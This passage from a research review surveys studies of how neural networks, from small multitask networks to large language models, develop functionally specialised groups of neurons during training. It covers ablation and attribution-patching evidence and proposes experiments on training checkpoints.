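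A second experiment tested whether networks reuse what they learn. The network had to perform two additions, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each. One set of weights for addition would have been enough, but the networks learned addition twice, and the masks for the two sums had little in common. After the researchers removed the weights that a feedforward network needed for the first sum, it still got 94% of the second sums right, but 20% of the first. For the LSTM, the figures were 100% and 2%.

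Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where inputs enter and outputs leave than on how similar the functions are. To reuse one adder for two pairs of numbers, a network would have to send both pairs to the same place and each answer to the right output. They suggest that this routing is hard to learn because the same weights must also do the computation.

*Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* reports that other recurrent networks use common patterns of activity for different tasks. This reuse need not contradict the finding that units specialise. In the network that Yang and co-authors trained, all 20 tasks used the same stimulus inputs and response outputs, so tasks could share units without any extra routing.

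### Two halves joined by a few connections

The clusters in image classifiers' weights only partly match functions, but those clusters were weak. The match might be closer in a network with a much clearer structural division. Béna and Goodman (2021) tested this in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* by building a network from two recurrent halves of 100 neurons each. They connected every neuron to all the others in its half and controlled the number of connections between the halves.

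Each half of the network received a different MNIST digit. The network had to output one of the two digits, and which one depended on whether they were both odd, both even or one of each. Each half could therefore specialise in its own digit and send the other half only a single bit indicating whether that digit was odd or even.

If a fraction p of the possible connections between halves is present, the structural modularity is

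Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)).

With two equal halves, Q cannot exceed 0.5. Béna and Goodman measured functional specialisation in three ways:

- **Retraining:** they passed each half's activity through a layer of only five neurons, then retrained the final output weights to name one of the digits. Without this narrow layer, retraining worked well even if the recurrent weights were random.
- **Weight masks:** they found the 5% of weights most useful for naming a digit and counted how many were in each half.
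- **Correlation:** they kept one digit fixed, varied the other and measured how similar a half's activity remained.

Each method gives each half two scores, one for its own digit and one for the other half's digit. Specialisation is the difference between the two scores divided by their sum, as in the comparison of task variances. If a half identifies its own digit with 90% accuracy and the other digit with 60%, its specialisation on the first measure is 0.2.

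| Connections present in each direction | Q | Functional specialisation |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 0 | Little or none |
| About 1,800 (18%) | 0.35 | Little or none |
| About 1,100 (11%) | 0.40 | Weight-mask measure begins to rise substantially |
| 100 (1%) | 0.49 | The other two measures begin to rise |

A small number of connections can carry a lot of information, which may explain why such a strong division had so little effect. Identifying one of ten digits takes only 3.3 bits, and the halves exchanged signals over several time steps. A few dozen connections could therefore send the whole answer, or enough detail for the receiving half to work out part of the answer itself. The measure Q counts connections but doesn't measure how much information they carry.

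*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) used halves of only 25 neurons each and replaced the weight masks with ablation as one of the three measures. Specialisation was again weak even at values of Q above 0.4 and rose sharply only near the maximum. The "dynamics" in the title are changes in specialisation while a trained network processes an input, not during training.

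A network can also have functional modules without much structural division. In Yang and co-authors' networks, units in the same cluster could have quite different connections because they preferred different stimuli.

### Function before structure

All these experiments were on trained networks, so they do not show whether functional or structural modules form first. Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, tracked both kinds of module during training. They trained a recurrent network of 40 neurons to remember two independent bits, each of which an input pulse could switch on or off. Before training, they divided the neurons into two groups. They penalised the mutual information between the groups' activities, which a second network estimated throughout training.

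Tomoda and colleagues calculated functional modularity from the correlations between neurons' activities, and structural modularity from the recurrent weights. Averaged over 20 runs, functional modularity was 0.30 with the penalty and −0.02 without it. All the networks learned the task, with or without the penalty. In ten of the runs with the penalty, the weights did not form clear modules. The researchers examined one of these runs and found that one group of neurons did nearly all the computation while the other was largely disconnected, which also satisfied the penalty.

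In the other ten runs, functional modularity rose quickly within the first 300 training steps, while structural modularity rose more gradually. Functional modularity also rose first in a different kind of recurrent network that learned to separate two mixed signals. In that task, removing the L2 penalty on the weights left functional modularity almost unchanged, at 0.38, but reduced structural modularity from 0.088 to 0.013.

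Tomoda and colleagues suggest that functional specialisation probably drives the reorganisation of the weights. However, function may have become modular before structure because of their set-up, in which the penalty acts directly on activity and changes the weights only to change activity. Random starting weights between the groups may also keep structural modularity low until the L2 penalty shrinks them, even if they no longer matter much to the task. The experiment therefore shows that function can become modular before structure, but not that this happens without a penalty that favours it.

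In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained feedforward networks with three hidden layers to apply five rules to pairs of binary numbers: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). Each rule had its own set of outputs. They did not divide the networks into groups in advance. They trained each network with an L1 penalty at one of four strengths, including zero.

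At each checkpoint, they estimated how much removing each weight would change the outputs for each rule. For every rule, they kept the most important quarter of the weights in each layer. If p_r is the share of a weight's importance that belongs to rule r, its specialisation is

z = (Σ p_r² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5).

A weight's score, z, is 0 if it matters equally to all five rules, 0.375 if it matters equally to two, and 1 if it matters to only one. A layer's score, M, is the average of z over its weights, with important weights counting more.

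Between epochs 1,000 and 5,000, the median M in the deepest hidden layer rose from 0.52 to 0.88 with a penalty of strength 5, and from 0.73 to 0.87 with strength 10. Without a penalty, it rose only slightly, to 0.28. The first layer remained less specialised than the deepest under every penalty. These results come from 30 runs at each strength. There were no checkpoints before epoch 1,000, by which time most of the specialisation may already have formed under the strongest penalty.

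The separate outputs may partly explain why the deepest layer is more specialised. Weights near these outputs can easily serve a single rule, while those near the shared inputs process numbers that all the rules depend on.

Shi and colleagues also connected the specialised parts in new ways. They used the part for addition to calculate a + b, then fed the result and a into the part for multiplication. This produced a(a + b) with substantial accuracy, without retraining. The learned parts were therefore reusable, but the researchers supplied the routing, which Csordás and colleagues believe is hard for networks to learn.

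### Interference, scarcity, sparsity and architecture

Interference between tasks is a natural explanation for specialisation. If changing a weight helps one task and harms another, training should tend to move the tasks onto different weights. The poor transfer between faces and objects fits this explanation, and so do the results of *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, which analyses 20 networks trained on five tasks. Four of the tasks produced largely overlapping patterns of activity, while the fifth, which made different demands on working memory, produced activity along almost entirely separate directions.

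Interference cannot fully explain why units specialise, however. Yang and colleagues trained ReLU and tanh networks on the same 20 tasks, and the units formed many clusters in the ReLU networks but usually only two in the tanh networks. In Csordás and colleagues' experiment, the two additions required the same computation, yet the networks performed them separately.

Limited resources can make specialisation more likely. When both halves of Béna and Goodman's network received both digits, the halves specialised mainly when each was too small to recognise both digits by itself. Shi and colleagues cite work by Yuhang Wu and co-authors that links modularity in recurrent networks to task demands and capacity. But limited resources can also force tasks to share weights. Csordás and colleagues trained a network on a sequence of tasks, each of which rearranged the pixels of MNIST digits differently.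 The last layer, which had the least capacity, ran out of spare capacity first, so later tasks had to reuse its weights.

Whether sparsity appears to increase specialisation depends on what researchers measure. In Shi and colleagues' networks, penalties that remove weights produced more specialisation than an L2 penalty, which mainly shrinks them. Yang and co-authors found that L1 penalties affected the number of clusters much less than the activation function did. Filan and co-authors' L1-trained image classifiers were less clusterable than networks with the same weights shuffled. These findings are compatible, because a penalty can leave each weight serving fewer tasks without grouping the units into clusters.

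Of the proposed influences on specialisation, architecture has the most consistent support, especially the arrangement of inputs and outputs. Separate inputs led to more specialisation in Béna and Goodman's 2025 networks and to duplicated adders in Csordás and colleagues' experiment. Parallel pathways can also specialise when they receive the same image. *An analysis of information segregation in parallel streams* (Tamura, 2024) found that colour and shape separated into different streams of a convolutional network in most runs, although the starting weights were random. Deleting the colour stream reduced accuracy on images of animate objects, while deleting the shape stream reduced it for animate and inanimate objects.

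Han and Sereno report that networks with two pathways, one for identifying objects and one for locating them, learned faster and were more accurate than networks with a single pathway. They suggest this may be because the two-pathway networks have fewer connections. Fully connecting two layers of 200 units each takes 40,000 weights, but splitting each layer into halves, with each half connected only to its counterpart, takes 20,000. These results do not show that an undivided network will develop separate pathways during training.

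### Predictions for language models

If language models behave like the networks Yang and colleagues studied, groups of neurons should specialise in processes that many tasks share, such as tracking quotations or comparing quantities, more often than in whole subjects such as law or chemistry. Such groups should be more likely to form because the activation functions in most transformers' feed-forward layers do not level off for large positive inputs. Weight decay, which acts like an L2 penalty, should produce less specialisation than a penalty that removes weights.

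In language models, specialisation should also be greatest in the middle layers. Shi and colleagues' networks had separate outputs for different tasks and specialised most near those outputs, but a language model uses one vocabulary for everything it writes. When addition and multiplication had common inputs and outputs, the networks shared most weights at the input and output ends.

Language models may learn the same function more than once, but they probably don't learn a separate copy for each position in a text, because a transformer applies the same weights at all positions. Duplication is more likely when the same problem can be written in different tokens, such as "17 + 25" and "seventeen plus twenty-five". Researchers could test this by learning a mask that identifies the weights needed for one form, removing those weights and measuring accuracy on the other form. If that accuracy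 barely changes, the model has probably learned two separate methods.

The effect of model size is harder to predict. Larger models have more capacity, which should weaken the pressure to specialise, but they also learn more tasks from the same text, which should strengthen it. If limited capacity is the main cause of specialisation, smaller models trained on the same data should have more specialised neurons for the tasks that models of all sizes can do.

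If function becomes modular before structure, ablations should reveal specialised groups of neurons at earlier checkpoints than clustering the weights does. Some models might have specialised groups but never develop clear clusters in their weights. Either result would require a comparison with the untrained model, since some neurons may respond more to code or French than to other text even before training.

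## Language models: when groups of specialised neurons form

Most of the evidence on the functional units that Teehan and co-authors asked about in 2022 comes from fully trained language models. Two studies have followed groups of specialised neurons during training, one through a whole run and the other through the first steps of a run.

### Finding the neurons behind a task

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for specialised neurons in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks from four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. For example, one physical task is to predict whether an object floats or sinks, and one social task is to say how someone feels after losing a competition.

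Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ in a detail that changes the right answer. After "The keys on the table" the verb should be "are", and after "The key on the table" it should be "is". To estimate how much each neuron contributes to such choices, Han and colleagues used attribution patching:

1. Run both prompts through the model. At the last token before the answer, record the activation of every neuron in the feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately.
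2. Subtract each neuron's activation on the singular prompt from its activation on the plural one.
3. Calculate the gradient of the model's preference for "are" over "is" with respect to each activation. This is the rate at which the preference would change if that activation alone changed.
4. Multiply the difference by the gradient, and add up the results over all pairs in the task.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 on the plural prompt and 0.5 on the singular one, and its gradient is 0.1. Its score is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.1 = 0.15, which estimates how much the preference for "are" would fall if the neuron's activation on the plural prompt were changed to 0.5. A neuron that responds to plurals but doesn't affect the verb has a gradient near zero, so its score is also near zero.

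Replacing the activations one at a time would take over a million runs for each pair, whereas one gradient calculation covers every neuron. However, the gradient method assumes that the effect of a change is proportional to its size, so researchers still need ablations to check the results.

For each task, Han and colleagues listed the highest-scoring 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. This overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for tasks from different domains. With lists of 2,000 neurons, two tasks would share about 457 neurons within a domain and 117 across domains. Two random lists of that length would share about two, so the overlap between domains is still well above chance.

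They then ablated the neurons on one task's list while the model performed a different task, replacing each neuron's activation with its activation on the other prompt of the pair. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 when they didn't.

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on same-domain tasks | Accuracy lost on other tasks |
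|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The average of 25.9 mostly reflects formal reasoning, which supplies 380 of the 580 same-domain combinations. Weighting the four domains equally lowers the average to about 19. For social reasoning, the difference between 7.9 and 2.0 points was not statistically significant.

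The losses also depend on the type of ablation, because activations from the other prompt push the model towards the wrong answer. In one 32-billion-parameter model, Han and colleagues instead set the neurons to their average activation. Same-domain losses were then 8.0 points for formal reasoning, 6.2 for language and just under 2 for each remaining domain, compared with about 0.6 on tasks from a different domain. Longer lists were less specialised. When they included the top 5% of neurons, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. The models therefore seem to have a few highly specialised neurons and many more that contribute to several kinds of task.

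Tasks in the same domain tend to use similar words, which could by itself make their lists of neurons overlap. Han and colleagues tried to recover the four domains from the similarity of the prompts' sentences, and scored 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. They scored 0.78 when they used shared neurons instead. Similar sentences probably still explain part of the overlap, because the estimated effect of belonging to the same domain was 0.14 when they controlled for sentence similarity, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 when they controlled for simpler measures of wording.

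They also ran the tests on the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. It does well on the language tasks, but on most reasoning pairs it prefers the same answer for both prompts. In GPT-2, overlap was 2.7 times as high within domains as across them, or 1.6 times as high without the language tasks. In the large models, it was 3.5 to 5.9 times as high. The test items alone therefore don't produce the full pattern. But GPT-2 differs from the large models in many ways besides ability, so an early checkpoint of one of those models would be a fairer comparison.

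### Decodable but not detachable

A model can represent a subject clearly without having neurons dedicated to it. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, studied three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, with 939,008 feed-forward neurons in total. They measured each neuron's average activity on questions from four subject areas: quantitative subjects, biomedicine, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. They divided each neuron's activity in an area by its total across all four, so a neuron with no preference has a share of 0.25 in each. No neuron had a share above 0.60, although a linear probe identified a question's area with over 85% accuracy.

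Between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons passed the same threshold when Armstrong and colleagues replaced the subjects with English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. They then set the 2% of neurons most selective for each kind of text to zero. On average, loss on that kind of text rose by 1.8 to 3.4 more than when they zeroed the same number of randomly chosen neurons, while loss on the other kinds hardly changed. A rise of 1.8 cuts the typical probability of the correct token to about a sixth of its previous value.

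Armstrong and colleagues describe the corresponding results for subjects as flat. However, removing a subject's most selective neurons lowered accuracy more than removing random ones did, by an extra 12 to 18 points on that subject and 3 to 8 points on the others. Neurons did specialise somewhat by subject, but far less than by language.

They conclude that dedicated neurons form only where the training text divides into parts with different tokens. Chinese and Python share few tokens, whereas questions about biology and physics use much of the same English vocabulary. The explanation is plausible, but they compared finished models and didn't vary the training text.

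Han and colleagues' physical and social reasoning tasks are also in English, yet they relied on partly different neurons. The methods may explain the disagreement. Armstrong and colleagues selected neurons by their activity, but a neuron can be equally active in every subject and affect the answer in only one. Attribution patching accounts for this effect. The categories also differ, since a subject such as biology involves many kinds of reasoning.

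The two studies agree on mathematics and code. In the larger models, arithmetic and code tasks shared neurons. In the smaller models, removing the code neurons lowered accuracy on mathematical word problems by 16 to 24 points. The exact figures are uncertain because that test used only 150 problems, and removing random neurons raised one model's score by 5 points.

### Following groups of neurons through training

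In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained two models to fill in missing text. They trained each for 200,000 steps on 40 gigabytes of web text and saved a checkpoint every 5,000 steps. One was Switch Transformer, a mixture of experts like OLMoE, with 16 experts in every second layer, only one of which processes each token. The other was T5, whose feed-forward layers are not divided into experts.

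Zhang and colleagues had to create the experts for T5 themselves, so they used an existing method to divide each feed-forward layer of the finished model into 16 groups of related neurons. They then applied the same groups to every earlier checkpoint.

They tested the neurons on hundreds of yes-or-no distinctions of three types: which of two senses a word has, whether a statement of fact is true, and the right answer in standard language tasks. For each distinction, they:

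1. took a neuron's highest activation in each text;
2. scored how well this number separates the two answers, from 0.5 (useless) to 1 (perfect);
3. averaged the scores of all the neurons in an expert to get the expert's score;
4. ranked the neurons in a layer by score, ranked the experts separately, and correlated each ranking with the one at the next checkpoint.

For experts, the correlation reached 0.9 after about 15% of training, but individual neurons took about 75% to stabilise. The number of experts with an unusual concentration of specialised neurons also rose early and then stayed fairly level. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a transformer first builds its modules and then refines what each neuron does.

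Part of the gap between 15% and 75% may come from averaging. Suppose that 10% of the variation in neurons' scores is common to all the neurons in an expert, 40% is stable but particular to each neuron, and 50% changes at random between checkpoints. Scores at neighbouring checkpoints would then have a correlation of 0.5 for single neurons but about 0.98 for experts of 200 neurons, because averaging cancels out most of the random changes but keeps the common variation. As a control, Zhang and colleagues measured random groups of neurons, which settled later than the experts. This shows that the neurons in an expert have something in common. But in this example random groups would have a correlation of about 0.5, the same as single neurons, so the control doesn't rule out averaging as a cause of part of the gap.

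The correlation also measures only how fast a ranking is changing, not how close it is to its final form. If the changes were independent, a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring checkpoints would fall to 0.35 between checkpoints ten apart. The rankings probably drifted less than this, because they changed more and more slowly during the runs.

### What grouping neurons into experts assumes

The grouping method assumes that every neuron belongs to exactly one expert, that all experts are the same size, and that no expert spans more than one layer. For T5, the groups come from the last checkpoint, so the results can show when those groups became specialised but not whether different groups existed earlier.

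Comparing the experts in trained models with random groups of neurons shows roughly how much the grouping captures. In T5, 34% of the experts contained unusually many of the best neurons for telling word senses apart, but so did 25% of random groups. For language tasks, the figures were 12% for experts and 0.7% for random groups. T5's accuracy also depended on its experts, falling to about chance when Zhang and colleagues added noise to the 3% that scored highest on a set of tasks.

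Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, allow modules to extend across layers. Their method sorts a trained model's neurons into modules and a collection of texts into topics at the same time, so that each module is as active as possible on its own topic. But it still puts each neuron in only one module and favours modules of similar size, so it would produce separate modules even in a model whose functions overlap heavily.

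In Switch Transformer, the groups are experts built into the architecture. Each expert trains only on the tokens it receives, which encourages specialisation, and its specialty depends on how the designers route the tokens. *EMO* (2026) introduces a mixture of experts in which all the tokens in a document must use the same pool of experts. Groups of its experts come to specialise in subject areas instead of surface patterns in the tokens, with no loss of overall performance.

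Zhang and colleagues also found that, in the lowest layer with experts in Switch Transformer, similar words soon came to rely on the same experts and continued to do so. Three higher layers showed the same pattern early in training but later lost it. This gives some support to the idea that lower layers settle first, though the evidence comes from one type of function in one model.

### Two grammar tasks in the first steps of training

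Li and Li (2026), in *Pre-carved Niches*, looked for specialisation much earlier in training. They trained the 410-million-parameter version of Pythia from scratch twice and applied attribution patching at every step. Most of their results cover about the first 85 steps, and some extend to step 165. They used 14 tasks: eight on language, four on physical reasoning and two on social reasoning.

For each task, they listed the top 1% of neurons (983 of 98,304). They measured the overlap between two tasks as the share of neurons on one list that were also on the other. Their percentages are therefore not comparable with those from the larger models.

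The main results concern two closely related grammar tasks. In one, the model chooses between the singular and plural of a regular noun, such as "boy" or "boys", after a word like "that" or "those". In the other, the noun is irregular, such as "axis" or "axes". Before any training, the lists of neurons for the two tasks had 15.3% of their neurons in common, or about 150 neurons, compared with the ten expected by chance.

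In one run, the overlap stayed between 13% and 16% for 17 steps. It rose by 6.7 percentage points between steps 18 and 19, then fluctuated, mostly between 24% and 44%. It rose by another 15.4 points between steps 79 and 80, then stayed between 53% and 61% for several steps. In the other run, the jumps came at about steps 24 and 75.

Li and Li describe this as the model locking in a division that already existed, but many of the neurons involved kept changing. Of the 518 neurons that the two tasks shared at step 80, only 165 had been shared at step 24. Around step 115, the overlap fell by 15 points and rose again, a swing almost as large as the second jump. Li and Li don't know why. They argue that the learning rate, which was rising throughout, doesn't explain the jumps, but they didn't vary it to check.

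They also looked for signs of competition between tasks. The neurons shared by the two noun tasks received over twice as much gradient as those used for a third grammar task, but their weight updates were about the same size, as expected with an adaptive optimiser such as Adam. The difference in gradient therefore doesn't explain how the groups formed.

Both jumps occurred only in language tasks. The physical tasks overlapped with one another about as much as with tasks from other domains, except for a brief rise between steps 19 and 23. The model had barely begun to learn the physical and social tasks. Li and Li suggest that specialisation appears only in domains that the model is learning. But language was the only domain where the model improved, so other differences between the domains could also explain the result.

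### Overlap before training: the network or the test items?

Even an untrained image classifier can have units that appear selective for faces, so some apparent selectivity at step 0 is not surprising. Li and Li attribute the early overlap to an interaction between the structure of the tasks and the untrained network, but do not establish the mechanism.

The test items may explain why the two noun tasks share neurons. In both tasks, only the last word of the prompt changes, for example from "that" to "those". Neurons whose activation happens to differ strongly between these words can therefore score highly on both tasks, even with random weights. The overlap would still be incomplete, because the score also depends on the gradient, which depends on the possible answers. In artificial test items, changing the answer word replaced about 85% of the neurons on a task's list.

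The third grammar task fits this explanation. Its prompts have an adjective before the missing noun, as in "this bad dish" and "these bad dishes", so the last word of both prompts is "bad". Every neuron in the first layer scored exactly zero on this task, while 39% to 45% of the neurons listed for the other two tasks were in that layer.

In each layer of Pythia, the feed-forward block runs in parallel with attention, so the first layer's feed-forward block receives only the current token. If that token is the same in both prompts, the block's activations would be identical whatever the weights are, and their difference would be exactly zero.

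When Li and Li inserted a random word or a punctuation mark before the noun, the number of first-layer neurons on the list hardly changed, which does not obviously fit the explanation. If the explanation is right, the last tokens of the two prompts should still have differed. Checking those tokens would show whether the result fits.

The overlap at step 0 is therefore weak evidence that modules exist before learning, but its later growth probably reflects learning. Choosing a plural noun after "those" depends on two neighbouring tokens. The second jump falls within the period when, as Belrose and co-authors found, Pythia relies most on such short-range statistics. The task with an adjective depends on a word further back, and the model began to make weak progress on it only after step 92. The two noun tasks may have begun to share more neurons simply because the model was learning the same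 word pairs for both.

The study is a preprint based on two runs of one small model, and the runs differed in numerical precision and possibly in other settings. It covers only about 0.1% of a normal Pythia run. Li and Li did not ablate the shared neurons to see what the model needed them for. They plan to repeat the measurements on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, where they expect specialisation for physical reasoning to appear.

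### Predictions from other networks

Results from multitask networks suggested that language models would have more neurons for processes that many tasks share than for whole subjects. Fully trained language models fit this prediction: arithmetic and code share neurons, while each school subject has few neurons of its own. But language models seem less prone to learning the same function more than once than the small networks that learned addition separately for each pair of inputs. Han and colleagues found that arithmetic problems in different formats, such as digits and words, relied on many of the same neurons.

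The prediction that specialisation would be greatest in the middle layers is only partly correct. In the study of four domains, neurons for every domain were concentrated in the middle and later layers, but language neurons were also common in early layers. Armstrong and colleagues, however, found most Spanish and Chinese neurons in the last layers. This is similar to the finding that multitask networks specialised most near their separate outputs, since Chinese text uses output tokens that English text doesn't.

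Model size has no clear effect on specialisation. Removing language-specific neurons did more harm in larger models, but the three models came from different developers, so size may not explain the difference. The ratio of within-domain to cross-domain overlap showed no consistent trend between 24 and 123 billion parameters. Han and colleagues favour interference between tasks as the cause of specialisation, but they did not test it against the other proposed causes. None of these studies measured the clusterability of a language model's weights, so it is still unknown whether language models become modular in function before they become modular in structure.

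### The missing experiment

To find out when groups of specialised neurons form, researchers would need to apply attribution patching and ablation to checkpoints from step 0 to the end of pretraining, using tasks from several domains. Suitable checkpoints are public. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 27 Pythia checkpoints that span the whole run. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses about 20 checkpoints from each of several larger models, including an OLMo-2 model with 13 billion parameters.

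*When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026) measures where in the network concepts affect a model's predictions. Between the first and last checkpoints, the centre of this effect moved to later layers in six of seven models by one method and in all seven by another. This shift doesn't show whether different abilities come to rely on different neurons.

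Prompts for different tasks should end in different words to avoid the problem with "that" and "those". Researchers would also need to record when the model becomes able to do each task, because attribution scores mean little for a choice the model can't yet make. If ablating a task's neurons selectively harms performance in that task's domain as soon as the ability appears, specialisation is probably part of learning the task. If the harm is general at first and becomes selective later, tasks probably start out sharing neurons and then separate, as expected if interference between tasks causes the separation.

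The extra seeds in *PolyPythias* could show whether the timing is consistent between runs, but its largest models, at 410 million parameters, are probably too small for most of the reasoning tasks.
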